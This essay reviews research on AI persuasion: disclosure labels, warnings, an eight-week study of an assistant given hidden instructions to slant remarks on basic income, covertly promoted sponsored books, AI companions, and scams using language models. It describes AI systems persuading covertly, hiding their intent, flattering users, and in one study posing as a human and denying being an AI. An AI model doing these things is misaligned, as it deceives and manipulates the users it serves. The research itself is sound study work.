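In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 people talk to GPT-4o, which tried to argue them out of a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts reject. They told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. Confidence in the conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and in the other beliefs by about 5, with no detectable difference between the AI and the supposed expert. If people changed their minds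 mainly because they considered AI neutral, the same arguments would have worked less well when they seemed to come from a human.

The deception worked only partly. In comments at the end, 45% of the expert group clearly described a human and 21% suspected an AI, while the rest wrote too little to tell. Belief changed by similar amounts in those who described a human and those who suspected an AI, though people weren't randomly assigned to these two groups.

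In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) used the same method for conspiracy theories about covid and got a different result. Confidence in the theories fell by 7 points when people thought they were arguing with an AI and by nearly 13 when they thought they were arguing with a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. The researchers had predicted a larger drop with the AI label, but participants considered the supposed human more neutral and less of a threat to their freedom to think as they liked.

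Ballot and colleagues suggest two explanations. Health is a more personal subject than most conspiracy theories, and people may have become warier of AI between the two experiments. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, but no equivalent group from the AI condition. If those doubters were unusually hard to persuade, excluding them would have made the human label look more effective than it was. The excluded participants resembled the remaining ones in age, education and initial belief, which makes a large bias less likely but doesn't rule it out.

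Revealing that a persuader is an AI therefore reduces its effect by about half at most, and sometimes not at all. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labelling a written message as AI-generated didn't reduce its effect. When an AI was presented as a human, it was never as someone the participant knew, so these experiments can't show how much more effective the same words would be under a friend's name.

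People do object to campaigns that use AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people each in the United States and the United Kingdom to imagine that a campaign they disagreed with wanted to talk to them about an issue they cared about. In some versions a human campaigner contacted them, and in others an AI chatbot did. In both countries, people rated AI contact more than half a point less acceptable on a scale from 1 to 7. They also thought worse of the organisation behind it and said they would be more inclined to avoid its campaigns in future.

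Yet they were no more or less willing to take part in the conversation itself. In the UK, people who avoid talking about politics were relatively more open to the AI than to the human. The American result pointed the same way but was too weak to be sure of. A chatbot may appeal to someone who finds political arguments with people unpleasant. But the conversation was imagined, and people who say they would take part may ignore a real message.

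### Can a warning protect people?

Warning people that an AI favours the other side is more pointed than telling them it is an AI. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss economic misconceptions with ChatGPT, whose task was to correct those misconceptions. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning also showed a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. These warnings made ChatGPT less persuasive.

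People who saw the strongest version also rated the chatbot as 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive. Their willingness to use AI to challenge their opinions again was 0.20 standard deviations lower, and their general trust in chatbots was 0.10 lower. The AI in this experiment argued for the consensus among economists, so the warnings made people more resistant to good information. A political leader who wanted followers to ignore AI fact-checks could use the same method.

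A more general warning may have fewer unwanted side effects. In Orchinik and Rand's *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), 3,208 Americans talked to an AI that argued about housing policy or one of 15 other political questions. Some first read a few sentences warning that people can instruct a language model to persuade and that it may present evidence selectively. The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48% (margin of error 37% to 59%) and had no significant effect on trust in AI generally. Also telling participants which side the AI would take made no detectable difference.

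The figure of about half depends on how one averages the results. People who hadn't seen the warning moved by an average of about 8 points on the 100-point scale, and the warning reduced this by about 2, which is closer to a quarter. The two averages weight the topics differently, and the change without a warning varied greatly from topic to topic. The AI also always argued against people with strong views, whose second answers tend to be somewhat more moderate anyway, so some of the measured change may not have been persuasion. If so, the warning prevented a larger share of the real persuasion than these percentages suggest.

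Participants also read the warning immediately before the conversation. Someone who had read it in a leaflet six months earlier might not remember it when talking to a persuasive AI.

Longer training has a similar drawback to the bias warnings. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a 15-minute exercise in which people played the part of a language model in training. It made them more resistant to manipulative appeals, but also to legitimate ones. Such training could make things worse for someone who already rejects most outside sources.

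Distrustful people may not need much warning. Orchinik and Rand point to earlier experiments in which people who distrusted AI were less persuaded by it. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) used transcripts from the 2024 trial in which a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories to examine how this resistance works. Some participants treated the AI as naive. One complained that it accepted anything in writing as true, and another wouldn't accept official government sources as proof. Facts persuade only people who accept their source, so someone who rejects every official source can dismiss all 37 claims.

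### Would people in retreat ever have the conversation?

All these trials paid people to talk to an AI. Outside an experiment, someone who ignores strangers and settles political questions with friends would delete the message or close the window. On this view, people who have retreated to personal contacts are safe from overt AI persuasion, however good it gets, because it never reaches them.

A low reach would also cancel much of the AI's advantage over older methods. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbots shifted views about college fees one and a half times as much as the video did. A campaign whose video reached twice as many people as its chatbot would therefore change more minds with the video. Videos usually reach far more than twice as many people, since few voters will spend ten minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot.

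Many people already use a chatbot and ask it questions themselves, which weakens this argument's assumption that they must first agree to talk to a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, and that politics is one of the subjects. In the October 2025 survey that Shin reported, about one in five American adults had got political information from a chatbot in the previous week, though by a rough calculation only about 7% had gone looking for it.

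Those figures are more than a year old, and chatbot use has probably grown since. They also count people who got information, not people whom an AI tried to persuade. An ordinary chatbot isn't instructed to persuade anyone, so most of these conversations differ from the ones in the trials. But the figures do show that many people would start a conversation with a chatbot without encouragement. Whoever controls a popular chatbot could change its instructions and reach all its users at once.

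Campaigns are also beginning to start AI conversations with voters. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly now use AI to exchange text messages with them. Someone who has retreated to personal contacts can ignore those messages more easily than an AI's answer to their own question.

Even someone who never talks to a chatbot will probably know people who do. Suppose one adult in five gets political information from a chatbot each week, and a person relies on ten friends and relatives who behave independently. The chance that at least one of the ten used a chatbot this way in a given week is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If the share is only one in ten, the chance is still 65%. Friends tend to have similar habits, so the chance will be lower in a circle of people who avoid AI. But when someone repeats a chatbot's claim, their friends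 hear it from a person they know and may never learn where it came from.

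## An assistant that argued covertly for eight weeks

Whoever runs a chatbot can use it for covert persuasion, having it promote a position in conversations about other things without telling users. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. That was too clumsy to go unnoticed, but covert persuasion could be much subtler.

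Trials of overt persuasion are a poor guide to how well covert persuasion would work. They may exaggerate the danger by paying people to discuss politics, but they may also understate it by testing only a ten-minute chat with an unfamiliar chatbot. Barnes worried about an AI that people talk to for months. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to testing that worry by giving people an assistant for everyday use and later changing its instructions.

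### A month of ordinary use, then a hidden instruction

In the summer of 2026, the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 of them enrolled. Participants got access to a chatbot platform the researchers had built, with web search, voice conversations and a choice of two commercial language models. Those who already used another AI could transfer a summary of their preferences, so the new assistant had some information about them from the start.

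For four weeks, participants earned small payments for weekly tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Their average trust in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. In early August, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active participants into three groups:

- 1,422 people got an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their view on universal basic income (the covert group).
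- 1,106 people kept the ordinary assistant (the control group).
- 632 people also kept the ordinary assistant, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey (the overt group).

A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everybody. Velez and colleagues chose this topic because few Americans have firm views on it and because it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs, money or automation. The assistant had a hidden instruction to add one or two sentences for or against the policy, only when the conversation offered a natural opening and at most once per conversation. It argued against the participant's existing view, or for a randomly chosen side if the participant was neutral.

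This went on for eight weeks, and everyone could earn four dollars for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. In the final survey, participants answered three questions about basic income, chatted with a separate chatbot, and answered the same questions again. That chatbot argued against the views of participants in the overt group and talked with everyone else about their impressions of autumn. The researchers measured the covert effect before this chat and the overt effect after it.

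### Eight weeks against one conversation

| | Covert, eight weeks | Overt, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Average shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift on a yes-or-no version of one question, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The yes-or-no version treats a payment of about $1,500 a month as a ballot proposal and counts neutral answers as votes against it. The covert result on this measure could easily be due to chance, since the margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, which includes zero. The 0.034 is only just statistically significant, on a test for movement only in the expected direction. Seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no effect and no sign of a growing one.

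The comparison somewhat favors the overt conversation, because participants answered right after it but may have read a covert argument weeks before the final survey. If the overt effect faded as fast as it did in the British trials, it would be about 0.14 after a month, still four times the covert effect. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later that would have measured the fading, but they cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

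A post hoc analysis also suggests timing mattered. Among people who had talked about something relevant to basic income within 24 hours of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099. But these people weren't randomly selected, so the difference could have other causes.

### Low exposure explains only part of the gap

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the topic of basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, they then added an economics story to each user's daily news digest and suggested questions about money and the economy to the home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had encountered the topic at least once, and it had come up in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

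Ordinary conversations gave the assistant a limited number of openings, and it used few of them. A classifier identified about 18 conversations per participant in which the person wrote something that could have led the assistant to raise basic income. It did so in 11% of them. With a less cautious instruction, the assistant could have brought it up far more often in the same conversations, though users would have been more likely to notice.

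The average of 0.034 includes everyone in the covert group, even those whose assistant never made an argument. To estimate the effect on the people who received one, Velez and colleagues divided the average by the share reached. Among those who took the final survey, being in the covert group raised the chance of receiving at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. This is lower than 60% because some mentions of basic income didn't argue for that side.

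effect on people reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07

The exact estimate is 0.068, assuming the hidden instruction had no effect on people who never received such an argument. If vaguer mentions of basic income also changed people's views, the effect per person reached was even smaller.

The people reached by the covert arguments moved about a fifth as far as the overt group, which moved by 0.36, so low exposure explains only part of the tenfold gap between covert and overt persuasion. The gap is roughly a factor of two from people the arguments never reached, multiplied by a factor of five from the arguments' weaker effect on the people they did reach.

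The covert arguments were short. When the assistant raised basic income, the sentences naming it totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat. A passing remark also gives people little reason to state an objection, so the assistant has little chance to answer one. The models could be more persuasive than this. In a separate test, one openly persuasive conversation about basic income moved people by 0.56 standard deviations with the platform's default model and 0.82 with the other.

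More exposure didn't seem to increase persuasion. Velez and colleagues used each person's conversations from the first month to predict how often the assistant would find an opening. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the high-exposure group's opinions shifted no further. This is weak evidence that exposure doesn't matter, because if each such conversation moved people by about 0.03 standard deviations, the two groups would differ by only about 0.03, which the experiment was too small to detect reliably. The result also can't establish what twenty or thirty persuasive conversations would do.

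### Trust in the assistant, and what users noticed

People who trusted the platform before the hidden instruction began moved by 0.060 standard deviations, and those who didn't moved by 0.021. This result bears most directly on personal trust, but it is inconclusive. A difference of that size would often arise by chance (p = 0.38), and by a rough calculation the true difference could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.13. Even the trusting group moved only a sixth as far as people who had one overt conversation.

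The covert group rated the platform as more biased and more intended to persuade them than the control group did, by about 0.12 and 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. People rated the overt chat more than a standard deviation higher on both bias and intent to persuade.

The average differences were small, but a few people may have been quite sure what was going on while most suspected nothing. At the end, the covert group trusted the platform as much as the others did and had sent about as many messages, although the weekly payment gave everyone a reason to stay. The reluctance to continue might be costly for a company, but a user who merely finds an assistant a bit preachy about economics may not discount what it tells them.

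Nobody else reads these conversations, so a relative can't point out the slant as they might in a family chat. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could look for it instead, by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers have become more political. This should work for a change that affects all users, but it would be much less useful against a chatbot that someone had set up to influence one particular person.

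### When people ask about the very thing being pushed

Covert persuasion works much better when it is about what the user came to discuss. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

With a search engine that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, about what chance would produce. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61.2% did. When the chatbot was also told to hide its intent, the figure fell to 40.7%, still far above the search engine's, and only 14.6% of people reported noticing any bias. But choosing a book is a minor decision, and people who want a recommendation and have no firm preference are easy to steer.

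In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those whose writing assistant favoured one side shifted both their text and their own opinions toward that side.

Velez and colleagues found something similar on their own platform during the first month. They paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which was secretly instructed either to present social media's benefits for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of eight weeks of remarks about basic income. About 0.10 remained three weeks later, and by the final survey the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The one-sided instruction was also more forceful than the one about basic income,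 so the topic may not explain the whole difference.

How often people bring up politics therefore matters. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), about 0.51% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in one week concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. Conversations touching on politics or social issues more broadly made up 5.75%. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, which used a narrower category and data from April and May, found that about half a percent of conversations were political and that only 3% of those ended in advice or a recommendation.

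Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of American conversations with Claude on Election Day were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the share in the earlier sample. Users were much more likely to ask for help with a decision in judicial races and on ballot measures than in prominent contests. A voter who asks an assistant about an obscure ballot measure that morning has raised the topic herself, probably has no strong view, and will vote before any effect can fade. A hidden instruction would be most likely to work in that situation, which the experiment on basic income didn't test.

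### Why the real risk could be smaller or larger

Velez and colleagues think covert persuasion would usually work less well outside their experiment. They picked an issue on which opinions should be easy to change, and politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas. They would expect smaller effects on opinions about abortion or in a presidential race. Their payments, news digest and suggested questions also gave the assistant more chances to persuade people than ordinary use would. People who raise politics with a chatbot unprompted are probably the most politically engaged, and their minds tend to be the hardest to change.

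On the other hand, the instruction was deliberately restrained. A determined company could also feed a model biased sources or train it to be more persuasive, which increased its effect in the British trials. Participants had used the assistant for only about four weeks beforehand. They also knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, and Orchinik and Rand found that even a few sentences of warning can weaken an AI's influence. But this awareness can't easily explain the gap between covert and overt persuasion, because the overt group had agreed to the same study and still moved by 0.36.

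Even a tiny effect could matter in a close vote. Suppose half of a state's voters used the same assistant and it raised their support for a ballot measure by one percentage point. Statewide support would rise by half a point, and the gap between yes and no would change by a full point. But the experiment can't establish that the one-point effect is real, and an assistant that half of all voters use would attract a lot of scrutiny.

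### From an assistant to a friend

People mostly use assistants for practical tasks. In an experiment reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 84.4% of 625 active ChatGPT users named productivity as their most frequent use. The paper also cites an analysis of more than a million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. A request for help with a spreadsheet gives an assistant no pretext for bringing up basic income.

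Low exposure and short remarks explain much of why the covert effect was small, and both are limits of a task assistant that is trying not to be noticed. An AI companion could behave more like a friend. It could bring up politics, ask what the user thinks, answer objections and return to the subject a week later without seeming out of place. Users would know that it was expressing an opinion, but not that somebody had chosen the opinion to influence them. Such a conversation could include nearly everything that made the overt chat effective while keeping its purpose hidden.

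It is less clear how much closeness would add. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a five-day trial with 992 people, found that repeated conversations did more than personalisation to make people feel close to an AI. Four weeks of regular use may therefore have created some closeness to the assistant in the basic income experiment too. But participants in the five-day trial talked about their relationships, which is rather different from planning a trip, and Velez and colleagues measured trust in the platform, not emotional attachment to it.

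The experiment also probably included few people in epistemic retreat, since they would tend to ignore an invitation to take part. Fewer than one in a thousand invited voters enrolled, and 61% of participants had voted in 2022, compared with 48% of registered voters in the three states.

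## Relationships with AI: companions and romance scams

Some people use a chatbot they know to be an AI as a friend, partner or confidant, and tell this AI companion things they would not tell an assistant that plans their trips. Others have an AI friend without realising it, because a scammer is using a language model to write to them as an invented person. In both cases the AI has become a personal contact, and someone who has stopped listening to journalists and officials may still listen to it.

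### How many people have an AI companion?

Estimates of the share of people who use AI as a companion range from 4% to about a third, depending on who is surveyed and how the question is worded. One of the highest comes from Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, which surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice.

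The figures for adults are mostly lower. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 4% of American adults said they had ever used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Among adults under 30, one in five used them for emotional support, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). But Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet make significant emotional or social use of AI.

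These results are compatible because they measure different things. A woman who regularly asks a chatbot how to handle arguments with her brother might count towards Elon's 27%, but she probably wouldn't say she uses it for companionship. Even people who do say so may not be very attached to it. In most countries in the Gallup study, young people were more likely to rate the quality of their AI companionship as medium than as high or low. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland.

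Whether people take an AI's advice may matter more for persuasion than whether they call it a friend. Kim (2026), in *사람보다 네가 더 좋아* ("I like you better than people"), describes a recruitment company's survey of 1,110 young South Korean jobseekers, 70% of whom had confided in a generative AI. Of those, 76% had acted on its advice. Asked whom they turned to first with a worry, 31% chose friends, 26% AI, 18% family and 13% a partner. Jobseekers who answer such a survey aren't typical of the population, but many of them already count AI among their trusted personal contacts, ahead of their relatives.

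### Loneliness and human friends

Young people in the Gallup study who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness. The researchers couldn't tell whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI companionship makes people lonelier, or whether something else, such as moving to a new town, leads to both.

Most of these young people have human friends. About 93% of everyone in the study reported at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if the remaining 7% were all among the 33% who used AI as a companion, at least 79% of companion users would have a strong in-person friend. So most of them have someone who could question a strange new opinion, provided they mention it.

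People may tell an AI companion things they don't tell their friends, though, so their friends can't correct them. The Christian youth organisation Young Life surveyed adolescents and young adults in 11 countries, and more than a third said they had an AI companion. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports that most of these users found it easier to open up to the AI than to some friends or family members.

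One experiment offers causal evidence, although it tested general assistants. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. The two-week group became less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. They were still less lonely than the other group two weeks after going back to AI. Some participants said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to ChatGPT.

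The evidence that loneliness fell was only moderately strong (p = 0.03), and most participants used AI for practical work. The result could be different for companion users, since someone who gives up an AI companion may feel the loss of its company. But the trial suggests that AI can reduce people's contact with each other even when nobody uses it as a substitute for a friend.

### Does a warmer or more familiar AI persuade better?

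A companion's charm might make its opinions more convincing, but people can like an AI without following its advice, and they can follow its advice without becoming much more confident that it is right. An experiment that measures only liking, compliance or confidence can't show whether the other two changed.

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) measured trust, persuasion and reliance separately in 407 British adults. Participants read about a fictional city planning flood barriers, and about experts who wanted to set money aside for the project's risks. They decided whether to approve this budget, then talked to an AI assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks. The assistant used the same arguments with everyone, but for a random half of the participants it added greetings, praise and emojis, and for a separately chosen half it explained the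 arguments in terms of the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

The plain assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding either warmth or tailoring alone made it about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale, but an assistant with both did about as well as the plain one. Neither feature had a detectable effect on trust. Tailoring made the answers longer, and both features made them easier to read. When Yazan and colleagues adjusted for length and readability, the reductions in persuasiveness from warmth alone and tailoring alone were no longer statistically significant. The study is therefore stronger evidence that warmth and tailoring didn't increase persuasion than that they reduced it.

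The assistant's style hardly affected what people decided. With every version, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected the budget switched to approving it, which suggests that most of the rejections weren't simply due to people being asked twice. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI trusted the assistant's competence less, yet were more likely to go along with it.

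This was one short conversation about an imaginary city, and emojis from a stranger are not much like friendship. A companion is more likely to show warmth by asking how the user's mother is doing after her operation. Akbulut and colleagues came closer to that in a five-day trial in which participants talked with an AI about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version of the AI remembered the earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire the participant had filled in, and a third had no personal information.

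Ratings of closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session with all three versions, or, by a rough calculation, from 3.9 on the first day to 4.5 on the fifth. Memory and personal details didn't detectably speed this up. They seemed to make people less willing to take the AI's advice on the first day, perhaps because the AI seemed presumptuous, but willingness then rose in every group.

After the last session, participants judged the AI's suggestions for unusual uses of a household object, some of which were impossible. Those with a personalised AI accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others did. People whose AI had a memory accepted somewhat more of the plausible ones, but this was one of many exploratory comparisons and may be due to chance. Participants did this task only once, so the results can't show whether five days of growing closeness made all of them more accepting.

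Another result is more worrying for people with few others to ask. By the end, participants were more comfortable seeking advice from a chatbot than from a friend, an expert or an acquaintance, even after Akbulut and colleagues adjusted for participants' initial comfort. Comfort with asking human advisers fell in two of the three groups, but not in the group whose AI used the questionnaire. The trial had no group that talked to people or to nobody, so the conversations may not have caused the fall. If they did, and if the effect lasts, people who use a companion could ask others less often and so have fewer mistakes corrected, even if the companion never says anything false.

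### An adviser that is always wrong

People might learn to ignore an AI that keeps misleading them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this with hard two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. Participants got only about half of them right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser that the researchers had told which answer to defend. In the first four conversations, the adviser always defended the right answer for some participants and always defended the wrong one for others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

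The table shows how many participants adopted the adviser's answer in that fifth conversation. In the first two experiments, the last question was one the participant was unsure about, and Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. In the third experiment, it was the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser always argued for a false answer.

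| Last question | Did participants learn the correct answers as they went along? | Persuaded after four right answers | Persuaded after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One they were sure about and had right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One they were sure about and had right | No | 38% | 48% |

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the unreliable adviser less. Without that feedback, its record made no detectable difference to how often they followed it (the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance). Noticing that an AI makes mistakes evidently isn't enough to stop people relying on it. In the second experiment, participants rated the adviser that was always wrong as wrong more often than the one that was always right, but they followed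 both equally often.

Users of an AI companion often get no feedback on whether its claims are true. They will discover a bad recipe when they cook it, but a man who is told that his sister resents him, or that a minister is corrupt, may never learn whether the companion was right. He might ask his sister, but he is less likely to do so once he believes she resents him.

Feedback can also help a patient deceiver. In the first experiment, some participants saw the adviser be right four times in a row just before it argued for a false answer. It persuaded 23 of these 24 people. The group was small and had been unsure of the answer, but a companion could give honest advice for months before anyone used it to mislead.

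A fourth experiment compared the AI with human advisers, who were other paid participants. Across all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with the participant from the start, people ultimately chose the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. When the adviser disagreed in the first conversation, the figures were 83% and 50%. In the last conversation, an AI with a perfect record persuaded 90%, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. Human advisers gained little from a perfect record. Of the people who talked to the AI, 94% correctly judged that it was one, so recognising it evidently didn't stop people from relying on it. But the human advisers were strangers who often knew no more about physics than the people they advised, so the comparison doesn't apply to a knowledgeable friend.

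Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, which seems to conflict with the finding that praise didn't help the flood-barrier assistant. But Yazan and colleagues assigned praise at random in the flood-barrier experiment, whereas the advisers in the other experiments flattered some people more than others and may have praised those who were already being persuaded. The flood-barrier result is therefore the better guide until someone randomises flattery in longer conversations.

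In a May 2026 survey of American users of language models, 39% said they were growing too dependent on the models for answers and 22% said they had felt manipulated, according to Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*. People who have felt manipulated may become more careful. But some manipulation goes unnoticed, so the 22% doesn't measure how often it happens.

### Has anyone tested a companion's influence on opinions?

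There seems to be no published trial in which a companion that people already use tries to change their opinions on politics, health or any other subject outside the relationship. The closest is the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which a familiar assistant's covert remarks barely changed opinions. Trials with companion apps have mostly studied other questions. For example, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) examined the social health and human relationships of participants, some of whom chatted with the companion app Replika for three weeks.

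One experiment shows that repeated contact with a chatbot can change a belief. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot tried to build a relationship with the user. Repeated contact with the relationship-seeking versions raised the impression that AI seems conscious by 11 percentage points and the belief that it is conscious by 5. A single conversation had no detectable effect on that belief. However, people may treat a chatbot's friendly behaviour as evidence about AI itself, and it is not evidence about unrelated topics such as vaccines.

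To test properly whether friendship with an AI makes it more persuasive, researchers would recruit people who already have an AI companion. Some would hear an argument from their companion, others would hear the same argument from an unfamiliar chatbot, and the researchers would ask everyone's opinion again a month later. This comparison might still understate the effect of friendship, because affection for the companion could make the unfamiliar chatbot more persuasive too. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) found that people's feelings about their own companion strongly predicted how they felt about a generic chatbot they were given in the study. The finding could also just mean that some people like chatbots in general.

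Jones and colleagues point out that growing trust could make an AI more persuasive than it appears in one-off trials, while experience of its mistakes could make it less so. For now, the most reasonable guess is that a companion arguing openly would be about as persuasive per conversation as any other capable chatbot, and that its main advantage would be having far more conversations. The evidence that affection itself makes people more likely to accept what a companion says is still weak.

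### How scammers use AI to build a friendship

Unlike the user of an AI companion, the victim of a romance-baiting scam believes they have met a person. The scammers often start with a text message supposedly meant for someone else, then spend weeks or months building a friendship or romance before steering the victim to a fake cryptocurrency investment. Much of this happens in guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where criminal groups force trafficked people to write the messages.

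For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 scam insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding targets and winning their trust, following scripts and detailed instructions. Senior specialists then took over to get the money.

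All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that their operations used ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to polish and translate their messages and to draft replies from the chat history. A victim could therefore fall in love through messages that a language model wrote and a trafficked worker pasted into the chat. None of the insiders reported an AI handling the whole friendship by itself, mainly because forced labour was still cheaper than the models. Gressel and colleagues expected falling prices to change this.

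The researchers found their 34 interviewees through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, so the group isn't a random sample of the industry. The interviewees' agreement is good evidence that the practice was common, but it can't show what share of scam messages a model wrote. The interviews ended in 2025, and scammers may use more automation now.

### A week of texting with a human and an AI

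Gressel and colleagues ran a small experiment to find out whether an AI could build the friendship without human help. Participants agreed to spend a week texting two people on WhatsApp, each for at least 15 minutes a day, supposedly for a study of how people form relationships online. One partner was a university staff member. The other was an AI posing as a person, built on two models that are now old, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both partners followed a plan based on real scammers' methods but kept the conversations platonic. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

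Participants trusted the AI more than the human partner. The difference was clearest on questions about emotional trust (p = 0.004), but the difference in perceived reliability could have been due to chance (p = 0.076). Participants sent most of their messages to the AI. One called it "a very good listener", and another found its company "almost addictive". When asked to install an app, 46% did so for the AI and 18% for the human.

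Those percentages come from only 22 people, of whom about ten complied with the AI and four with the human, so the true rate for the AI could be anywhere from about 27% to 65%. Each person received both requests, and the strength of the comparison depends on how many agreed to both. If all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI, a standard exact test gives a p-value of 0.03, which most researchers would call significant. If none of them did, the p-value is 0.18, and the difference could easily be chance. The compliance result is therefore less certain than the result on trust.

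There are other reasons to doubt the gap. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, and some people may have had more use for the second. The human partners had six hours of training and texted as part of their regular jobs. Real scammers have months of practice and may face violence for missing a quota, so an AI that was more attentive than university employees wouldn't necessarily do better than they would. Ten of the 32 people who started the main study dropped out. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to lack of time or interest, but people who disliked the conversations may have been more likely to leave.

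Installing an app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings. And because the researchers had asked participants to keep chatting, the experiment can't show how many people would reply to an unexpected message from a stranger. In the formula's terms, it measured something like acceptance among people the AI had already reached.

The study does show that an AI can pass as a human friend for a week, at least with people who have no reason to expect an AI. One participant became suspicious because the replies were so caring and asked whether the partner was using AI, but accepted the denial. After learning that one of their two partners had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one.

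Gressel and colleagues think this was hindsight, with people reinterpreting oddities they had previously explained away. Alternatively, the signs may have been fairly clear to anyone who knew to look for them, in which case telling people that an online friend may be an AI could help. But participants had two partners to compare and knew that exactly one was artificial. It is harder to judge a single online friend, and many real scams involve a human working with a model.

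### Who is most likely to form such a tie?

The best evidence about loneliness and scams comes from the insiders. They said that operators look for people who have money and seem easy to manipulate because they are lonely, eager for contact, quick to reply and not very sceptical. Operators drop people who rarely answer or keep expressing doubts, the insiders said. Loneliness therefore increases the risk partly because scammers select for it. This fits the earlier survey, in which scam victims were somewhat lonelier than people who had engaged with a scammer but lost nothing.

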